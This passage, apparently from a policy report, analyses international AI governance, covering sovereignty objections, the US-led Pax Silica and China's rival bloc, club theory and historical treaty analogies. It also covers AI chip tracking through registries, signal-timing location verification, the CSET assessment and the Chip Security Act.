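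States have also found compromises between secrecy and inspection. The 1972 missile freeze relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Utah for thirteen years, while American inspectors did the same in Votkinsk. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into commercial plants, where the host may cover sensitive equipment if it addresses the inspectors' concerns in another way. All of these agreements concern physical objects, as would a limit on chips, which inspectors can count without access to a model. Checking a rule about what a model may do would require much more access, unless engineers can develop a working method for checking a training run without revealing its contents.

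The secrecy objection also applies to export controls, which some governments prefer to treaties. According to Ansari, the controls rest on the assumption that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale and what for, but they provide no way to do it. BIS has begun to fill this gap by requiring a Chinese company that wants H200s to describe how it screens remote users, and the exporter to list any of those users who are in China or belong to Chinese groups. Chinese companies that accept these terms give a rival government more information than they might have to give a neutral agency, and get none in return.

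### Governments that voters can remove

Kratsios has made the democratic argument most fully. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". In the Security Council, he said that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

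The sovereignty objection is serious because international rules are harder for voters to change than national ones. Voters who dislike a national AI law can elect people who will repeal it, but they cannot vote out a UN official or another country's government. In the General Assembly, an unelected government's vote counts as much as an elected one's. A treaty can also bind a country long after the government that signed it has lost power. Because AI changes every few months, a rule that is hard to amend could soon do more harm than good.

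One reply is that states have always been able to bind themselves, and that they exercise their sovereignty when they do. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, heard a dispute over Germany's refusal to let the British steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, but Germany argued that letting the ship through would violate its neutrality. The court ruled against Germany and called the right to enter into international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty".

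One reply to the sovereignty objection is that states join treaties by choice and can leave them. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, which is more support than an ordinary law needs. The country has also withdrawn from treaties it no longer wanted, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. But Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion, and a small state that could buy AI chips only by joining an agreement would also have little choice. The reply is therefore stronger for the United States and China than for countries that depend on them.

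The objection also does not apply to most of what the UN does now. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, answered Kratsios in September 2025 that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions". Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can bind anyone. The democratic argument would apply to a future treaty with enforcement powers, which the Advisory Body did not propose.

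The sovereignty objection also applies to American policy. The US government decides which customers a data centre in Malaysia may serve with American chips, though Malaysians did not elect it. The November rule covers chips already abroad, including those whose present owner took no part in the original sale. American officials could answer that a seller may set conditions for its own products, but the members of a treaty could say the same about the chips they sell.

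Elected governments also disagree with one another about binding safety measures. Most of the 20 or so countries that asked for them are European democracies, whose leaders also answer to voters. If an American model can break into a German company's computers, Germans have an interest in how its developer tests it, but they can't vote in American elections. National accountability is a good reason for states to approve common rules at home before being bound by them, but it doesn't show that each state can protect its people alone.

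### Self-reliance and the meanings of AI sovereignty

Supporters of self-reliance argue that dependence is a reason for states to build their own AI rather than rely on treaties. If a foreign government can withdraw a model within days, as the United States did in June 2026, it may keep a treaty promise only until it changes its mind. Chatham House notes that anxiety about access has already made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly, so dependence can limit a state's freedom even if it never loses access.

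Governments call this freedom AI sovereignty, but they mean different things by it:

| Who uses it | Term | What a sovereign state does |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of self-reliance, as US officials describe them | Digital sovereignty | Builds and controls every layer of AI at home |
| Kratsios | "Real AI sovereignty" | Owns and uses the best technology available, while its own companies develop |
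| Jacob Helberg, US under secretary of state | "Innovation sovereignty" | Contributes to future breakthroughs alongside trusted partners |
| China's position paper | Digital sovereignty | Chooses its own path and suppliers, without having to take sides |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | Sovereignty within reach | Controls where models run, how people use them, and its own data and rules |

Helberg introduced his term in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he defined sovereignty as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" rather than the ability to recreate today's technologies. Kratsios likewise called complete self-containment unrealistic for any country. They are right that self-containment is costly, as the chip supply chain shows, but under both definitions a country can buy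 American technology and still count as independent.

In New Delhi, Kratsios promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure for other countries and added, "They build it; it's yours." Nine months later, the November rule limited whom the owners of such infrastructure could serve. A country can therefore own American chips on its own territory and still need Washington's permission for some uses.

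Global Times summarised China's position paper in a headline as a call for "equal AI sovereignty". Tao and Sun report that the paper opposes technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements". That position would rule out most American chip controls, and it would also be hard to reconcile with China's own rare-earth rules of October 2025, which extended to foreign factories. Each government defines sovereignty in a way that condemns the other's controls more than its own.

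Woodward and Rogoyski's version is the most useful for a country that is neither the United States nor China. It does not include training models at the leaders' pace, because a state that matched the leaders today would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much in three years to keep up. A state could instead run open-weight models on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this option is more exposed to politics than people assume, and the computers would still contain imported chips.

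Self-reliance would not protect a state from foreign AI either. A country with excellent models of its own could still be attacked by someone else's, and better models would help it only with defence. If many countries built advanced AI, all of them would have to sign any agreement to restrain it. Because compute is now so concentrated, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most advanced AI development.

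## Cooperation within blocs instead of worldwide

The United States and China could cover most advanced AI with one agreement, but each is gathering its own group of partners instead. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, told the American group in June 2026 that "no single nation holds every link in these technologies' supply chains," according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The UN's advisers started from much the same premise, but the US government rejects their conclusion and argues that the countries holding the links should cooperate with one another.

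### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Jacob Helberg launched it on 12 December 2025, when the United States signed a declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026)). HIIA's *Pax Silica* identifies a direct precursor in Washington's Clean Network of 2020, which aimed to keep Chinese firms out of telecommunications.

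Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. India had a particular reason to welcome it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for India's purchases of advanced chips, whereas Pax Silica promises to try to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

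At a second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, the group gained Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. The European Commission signed for the EU. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting total at 24 signatories. The Netherlands is the most important newcomer because ASML is Dutch. Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement but has not signed the declaration, even though the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* concludes that the United States could not secure the AI supply chain without Taiwan. Canada and Mexico are also outside the group, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports their absence as one of several criticisms.

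On 15 November ten members (the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India) signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would likely sign a week later.

| Text | Signatories | On supply | On AI systems |
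|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 24 by June 2026 | Reduce dependencies, protect sensitive technology, share access | Calls trustworthy systems essential |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Joint research, investment and exports | Favours "pro-growth" regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Define and protect critical technologies and infrastructure | Plans working groups on policy, adoption and security |

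### Commitments and money

None of these texts is binding. In the original declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, governments "encourage", "endeavor" and "intend". Its firmest passage is on coordinated enforcement to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* is a milder version of the same text. It omits that phrase and a tribute to President Trump, and it replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies". A government that trades heavily with China would find the milder version easier to sign, but would be promising less.

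The San Francisco Declaration is more specific about what members should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists sensitive technologies, including materials, software and know-how that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage, and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Common definitions could still lead to common export controls, which would close some of the gaps that appear when one supplier sells what another withholds.

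The planned US funding for Pax Silica is small. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund and to attract private and sovereign-wealth investors. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be about 0.15% of what TSMC plans to invest in Arizona.

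Up to $50 million more would fund Pax Pass, a system for moving chips and other AI goods through customs faster. Shippers would prove cryptographically what a cargo is and where it came from, software would assess the risk, and approved shipments would skip some of the queue. The pilot is planned for Panama and could later extend to other members. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no record of the contract being awarded.

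None of the three texts requires a developer to test a model, report an accident or limit a training run. Helberg called the June statement the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In its only passage on regulation, the signatories support rules that promote innovation and investment. Helberg told the summit, "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." The San Francisco working group on security could in theory take up model safety, but its stated subject is protecting the supply chain. Members have therefore agreed to cooperate on AI's inputs and, as far as they have agreed on anything about AI itself, to regulate it lightly.

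Membership does not guarantee supply either. The American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June also applied to users in member countries. That month, India's technology ministry was asking Washington for an assurance against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", according to an IANS headline. The new American chip rule restricts sales to Singapore, a founding member that had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule took effect. Members have only a weak reason to accept rules in return for the club's main benefit if its leader can withhold that benefit from them.

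### China's organisation

China is setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn. At the 2026 conference, held from 17 to 20 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues report that China's planning agency also released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

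The Chinese programme includes security governance, so it has more to do with AI itself than Pax Silica does. Earlier that July, at a UN summit in Geneva, a Chinese state research academy had invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. These offers do not yet oblige Chinese developers to do anything, and a country that joined would gain no say over how DeepSeek or Moonshot trains its next model.

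China also has fewer scarce goods to offer. Huawei has no AI chips to spare for export. Chinese open-weight models are useful to poorer countries, but anyone can download them, so a government does not have to join an organisation to get them. China could withhold minerals, engineering help or loans for data centres from governments that don't join, so these are probably better reasons to join than the models.

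After the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs and deprive American companies of customers. The point about costs is sound, since the estimates for duplicating chip factories and refineries are very large, but China is duplicating them too. Helberg said the week after the launch that Pax Silica was meant to strengthen its members, not to penalise China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

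### What middle powers can pool

Countries that lead neither bloc could pool their resources. The EU has gone furthest. Since 2018 it and its member governments have bought supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, which gives researchers and small companies time on them. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as H100s, which gives it less than a third of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. In 2025 the EU announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. All five would have about 2.5% as many AI chips as the world had in 2026.

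The pooled chips are enough to run open-weight models for public services and to train useful ones, but not to keep up with the leaders. Most of the chips are American designs, so pooling lets members bargain with a larger order but does little to reduce their dependence on American technology.

Pooled data has an advantage over pooled compute because members can keep control of it. Under the European Health Data Space, a law that came into force in 2025 and will apply in stages, researchers will request access to patients' records from several countries and analyse them inside a secure computer system, taking away only the results. A group can still grant or refuse access to such data, which it cannot do with public web text.

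Some middle powers have much stronger leverage than these projects suggest. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines and South Korea stopped selling high-bandwidth memory, they could halt most of the growth in both American and Chinese compute. In principle, they could make sales to the United States and China conditional on safety rules. But ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, develops its light sources in California, which gives Washington some control over them, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. For now, both countries use their leverage within an American-led group.

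### Why small groups agree

Economists call a group a "club" if its members share a benefit they can deny to outsiders. James Buchanan set out the theory in 1965, with swimming pools as an example. In the same year, Mancur Olson explained why small groups cooperate more readily than large ones. Each member of a small group gets a larger share of the benefit from its own effort, and the others notice if it stops contributing.

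Consensus also becomes harder to reach with each added participant. If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them accept it is 60% for ten governments (0.95¹⁰), 29% for 24, and about one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the UN. In practice, negotiators improve these odds by changing the draft until reluctant governments can accept it, which usually weakens the text. Pax Silica's two versions may be an example of this.

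The power to exclude helps with a second problem, which is that a state can enjoy others' restraint without practising any. Suppose that one more state keeping a safety rule is worth b to that state itself, and that keeping the rule costs it c. If club members also receive a good worth g, such as access to chips, a state gains by joining when

b + g ≥ c

With b = 1 and c = 3, no state would keep the rule for its own sake, so the good has to be worth at least 2 to a state for it to join. If access to the club's chips is worth 4 to a state that has none, that state joins, because 1 + 4 is more than 3. A state that can already make most of what it needs might value access at only 1 and would then stay out, because 1 + 1 is less than 3.

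The numbers are invented, but the pattern applies to AI. A club based on chips most easily attracts countries with no chip industry, whose conduct matters least because they could not train a dangerous model. As China's own chip production grows, it needs the club's chips less.

### The rival outside

A club without China would leave out only 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, so its members could reduce the risk of accidents, whatever China did, by agreeing on tests for their own developers. But an agreement to slow down would be hard to sustain. If members were six months ahead and halved their pace while an outsider continued at full speed, the outsider would catch up in a year. Members who foresaw this would probably refuse to slow down.

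Excluding a rival also reduces the club's leverage over it. China began to build its own chip supply chain in earnest because it could not rely on foreign suppliers, and its mineral controls have led Pax Silica's members to start building their own refining capacity. In the repeated game, a threat to cut off supplies restrained only a state that depended on the other's supplies. If Pax Silica succeeds with minerals before China succeeds with chips, the United States will have less to fear from breaking an agreement, so China will have less reason to trust one. If both succeed, neither will be able to punish the other by cutting off supplies.

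Pax Silica's members might reasonably give up leverage that they could use to negotiate a treaty. A country that fears a mineral embargo during a war over Taiwan cares more about surviving the embargo than about a treaty that nobody has proposed to it. Securing supply still conflicts with preserving leverage, and Pax Silica's texts deal only with security of supply.

### How a club can grow

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how a club can become a worldwide arrangement. Some two dozen governments and the European Community agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The members, which included most of the big producers, banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The treaty also provided for bans on some products containing CFCs, so outsiders risked losing both supplies and customers.

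China and India still refused to join at first, because they wanted cheap refrigerators and had caused little of the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. In the inequality, the trade measures raised g and the fund lowered c. Companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, which lowered c further. The harm to health was large enough that the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use.

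From 1949 the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. All members had to agree before one of them could sell a listed item. Companies sometimes evaded the controls, as when Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers in the early 1980s. CoCom probably helped keep Soviet computing behind, so it did not fail at its own aim. But it never produced rules that both sides followed, because there was no particular practice the Soviet Union could change to gain access to the technology.

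A group of countries that admits a rival without first agreeing on binding rules can lose its ability to act. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and leaves each government to decide on its own exports. Because it works by consensus, Russia has been able to block new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States and its allies have had to coordinate some of their chip controls outside the arrangement.

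Pax Silica currently resembles CoCom more than the Montreal ozone treaty. It admits "trusted partners" and has published no standard of conduct that China could meet to join. For it to grow as the Montreal treaty did, its members would have to adopt a safety rule for AI and offer chips to any state that kept it, while China still wanted the chips badly enough to accept the rule. The treaty proposals that would restrict chips to compliant states have this design, but no government has adopted it.

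Such a club would also have to know where its chips went. At the June summit, the UAE proposed a platform to verify the location, control and authorised use of American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). This would go further than Pax Pass, which is designed to check shipments at customs, not what buyers do with them afterwards.

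## How AI chips can be tracked

Tracking AI chips means recording who has each chip and checking that the record is accurate. One part of this is location verification, which uses signal timing, inspection or records to check where a chip is. Most practical work on tracking comes from efforts to enforce US export controls, because the US government already needs to know where exported chips end up.

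### The scale of smuggling

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Tavenner describes this as one or two cutting-edge supercomputers' worth of compute. It is about 2% of all the AI chips in the world. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, puts the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

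Researchers base such estimates on known cases. American indictments and news reports have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one that moved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A ring that supplied China made $2.5 billion in sales, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

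These cases set a minimum, and a statistical model has to estimate the rest. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden and ten times if 90% is hidden, so the same evidence can support totals that differ by a factor of five. But few people still dispute that smuggling happens on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was no evidence of it, but in December 2026 he admitted that banned chips had leaked to China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chips & compute*.

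### From the factory to the data centre

A tracking system would start with a registry, a database listing each chip's serial number, model, owner, intended location and the date of its last check. The best place to register chips is the packaging plant. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through a few such plants, so registering them there would show how many exist. Recent chips also contain a secret cryptographic key. A chip can use its key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it, so the chip's identity is harder to fake than if it relied on a printed number.

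The owner would then report every sale and transfer. At present a chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, and the designer often has no contact with that company. If both seller and buyer had to report, the registry could match their reports and flag any chip reported as sold but not as received. It could also compare the number of chips made with the number accounted for. If a designer had made 1,000,000 chips, of which 940,000 were in data centres, 45,000 were in transit or storage and 10,000 had been scrapped, 5,000 would be unaccounted for.

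Chips in transit are the hardest to follow, because they are switched off and cannot answer a signal. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats shipping and storage as a blind spot in the checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had sometimes hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can expose a particular smuggling route, but no agency can do it for millions of chips.

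Once the chips arrive, inspectors can check them against the registry without looking at every chip. If 10% of the chips registered at a large data centre are missing, an inspector who picks 30 entries at random and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. The inspector also has to choose the date, because a host who knows it in advance can prepare for the visit.

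A chip can stay at its registered location and still be used by someone its seller did not approve, because cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. Governments can therefore ask cloud companies to check their customers, as banks do. The company confirms who the customer is and who owns it, watches for unusually large rentals and reports suspicious ones. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, with a duty to report some large training runs. The department's rule of November 2026 creates a similar need abroad, because data centre operators must know which customers are Chinese to tell whether they have reached the limit for Chinese customers.

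Customer checks can show who is using a chip, which its location cannot. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The registry entry and the chip's position would be the same in both cases. But customer checks depend on the cloud company, which earns money from the customers it is supposed to question.

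### Timing a signal

In the last method, a computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance.

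Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and no signal on the internet can travel much faster over a long distance. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance between server and chip is

d = 200,000 × t / 2

where d is in kilometres and t is the time in seconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each millisecond saved reduces the limit by 100 kilometres.

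The chip is usually closer than the limit calculated from the delay, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way takes time to pass the signal on. If a chip is 500 kilometres away but connected by 700 kilometres of cable, the signal's round trip takes 7 milliseconds, and the equipment might add another millisecond. The server then measures 8 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 800 kilometres.

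Even a loose limit on a chip's distance from a server can show whether the chip is in a forbidden country, which is what matters for export controls. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong needs at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A chip that responds in 5 milliseconds is therefore not in Hong Kong. A slow response is ambiguous, because the chip may be far away or the network congested. The server can repeat the request at another time and use the fastest response.

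Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. If two servers 1,500 kilometres apart each get a reply within 10 milliseconds, each reply places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of that server, in a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres. The two circles overlap in only about 450,000 square kilometres. A third server, 1,500 kilometres from both of the others and with the same reply time, cuts the area to about 83,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Austria.

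The operator needs servers close to the chips to locate them more accurately. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres). A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. The method therefore cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it may not identify which country a chip is in near a border.

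The reply also doesn't show what the chip is computing, because a chip signs a random number in the same way whatever else it is working on. Nor does it show who is using the chip or how many other chips are working with it. Someone checking whether a company has broken a limit on training runs would learn from signal timing only where to start looking.

The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret, and someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by the small physical differences between chips. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It has not yet been shown to work on the many thousands of nearly identical chips in a large data centre.

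### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September. They judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In plain terms, a regulator has to be able to confirm the result, rely on its precision, trust that nobody has tampered with it and obtain it again later. They reviewed five categories of methods, one of which, geolocation, has three main types:

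| Method | How it works | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site and checks the chips | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips away for checking | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the chips in use | Not secure enough |
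| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals give a position | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest its position | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by signal timing | Landmark servers time the chip's replies | Meets all four criteria |

Some of the rejected methods also had problems with verifiability or accuracy. CSET calls the last method ping-based location verification, after the "ping" that one computer sends another to check for a response.

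The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. This result is strong because little is known about the true amount of smuggling, and the ranking did not change with the assumptions the researchers varied. However, the comparison covers only detection, not deterrence. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable.

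The running costs explain the ranking. IAPS, a think tank that had earlier proposed signal timing, estimated that a system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the larger sum would buy about 310 Nvidia B300 chips. If the system tracked a million chips, each would cost $2.50 to $12.50 a year to check, and another million chips would add little to the total. Inspectors, by contrast, have to travel to every new site. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up.

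Servers are only part of the expense, because engineers also have to change the chips' software, companies have to keep records, and officials have to follow up alarms. CSET therefore calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

CSET's preferred system would use signal timing for routine checks and send inspectors to investigate suspicious results. It needs both because even a good test produces many false alarms when most chips are where they should be. Suppose a system tracks 5 million chips, of which 50,000 have been smuggled. If, to use invented rates, it flags 90% of the smuggled chips and 1% of the others, it raises 45,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones. In practice, alarms from the same site would cluster, making a smuggled batch easier to recognise, but inspectors would still have to visit.

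Visits are a bottleneck because BIS, the agency that enforces the export controls, has few staff to make them. BIS will not catch more smugglers by getting more leads if nobody has time to follow them up, but good leads could still help its existing staff decide where to go.

The researchers also recommended that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, and decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. They said a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. But they recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a designer that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

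Feldgoise and his colleagues concluded that tracking would improve enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that "significant shortcomings" limit its value and have received too little attention. The method has limited accuracy and does not show who uses a chip. Older chips are also a problem. Nvidia's own tracking tool relies on signed self-reports, which the company says work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A well-resourced adversary could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The method would therefore work better against traders who want a quick profit than against a government prepared to spend heavily on hiding chips.

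Critics also worry about security. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) explains that CSET considered putting the signing function in software, hardware or firmware, the built-in code that controls a chip. Software would be cheapest and least secure. Hardware would be most secure but would exclude chips already in use. CSET chose firmware as a compromise, using a protected area of the chip that keeps data safe even if the rest of the computer is breached. R Street argues that connecting this area to a network would weaken the part meant to protect everything else, and that attackers could also target the landmark servers.

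This is a good reason to keep the signing function small and to let outside experts test it before millions of chips depend on it. It matters most for data centres that their owners keep off the internet. These could rely on inspections, as CSET's flexible approach would allow.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make tracking compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill applied to chips and computers in the two export categories for advanced AI hardware. Exporters would have to equip them with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them.

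The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a supporter of tracking who has no legal training, quotes the text and compares it with the original:

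| Requirement | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies report failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Exported chips have the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

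If the March version became law in December 2026, exporters might not need the first mechanisms until December 2027, or any stronger ones until the end of 2030. By then Chinese factories may be producing enough chips to make American ones less important.

The March version does not require signal timing, and the Commerce Department could accept software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random or at short notice. The CAIS Action Fund defends the bill's flexibility and says that companies, not the government, would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This arrangement addresses some of the worry about surveillance, but BIS would see less than under the central system CSET prefers.

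The industry's doubts about feasibility look weaker since November 2026, when MIT Technology Review interviewed Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account depends on the word of a politician who wants the bill to pass. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

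Nvidia's conduct supports him. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool it introduced in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are in authorised places. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the number Nvidia will make in 2026. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for firms that refuse. The announcement shows that the basic technology works at some scale, but not how well it works against someone trying to fake a chip's location.

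The bill is now close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three chip laws in the text. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The negotiators may have changed the deadlines in the March version.

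### A registry that rivals could trust

The Chip Security Act would help the United States check what happens to the chips it exports. An agreement between the United States and China would need more, because each side would want to check the other. The Act covers only chips that leave the United States, so China would learn nothing about American data centres, which hold most of the computing power in the largest known clusters. It also would not help the United States check the chips China makes for itself, such as Huawei's.

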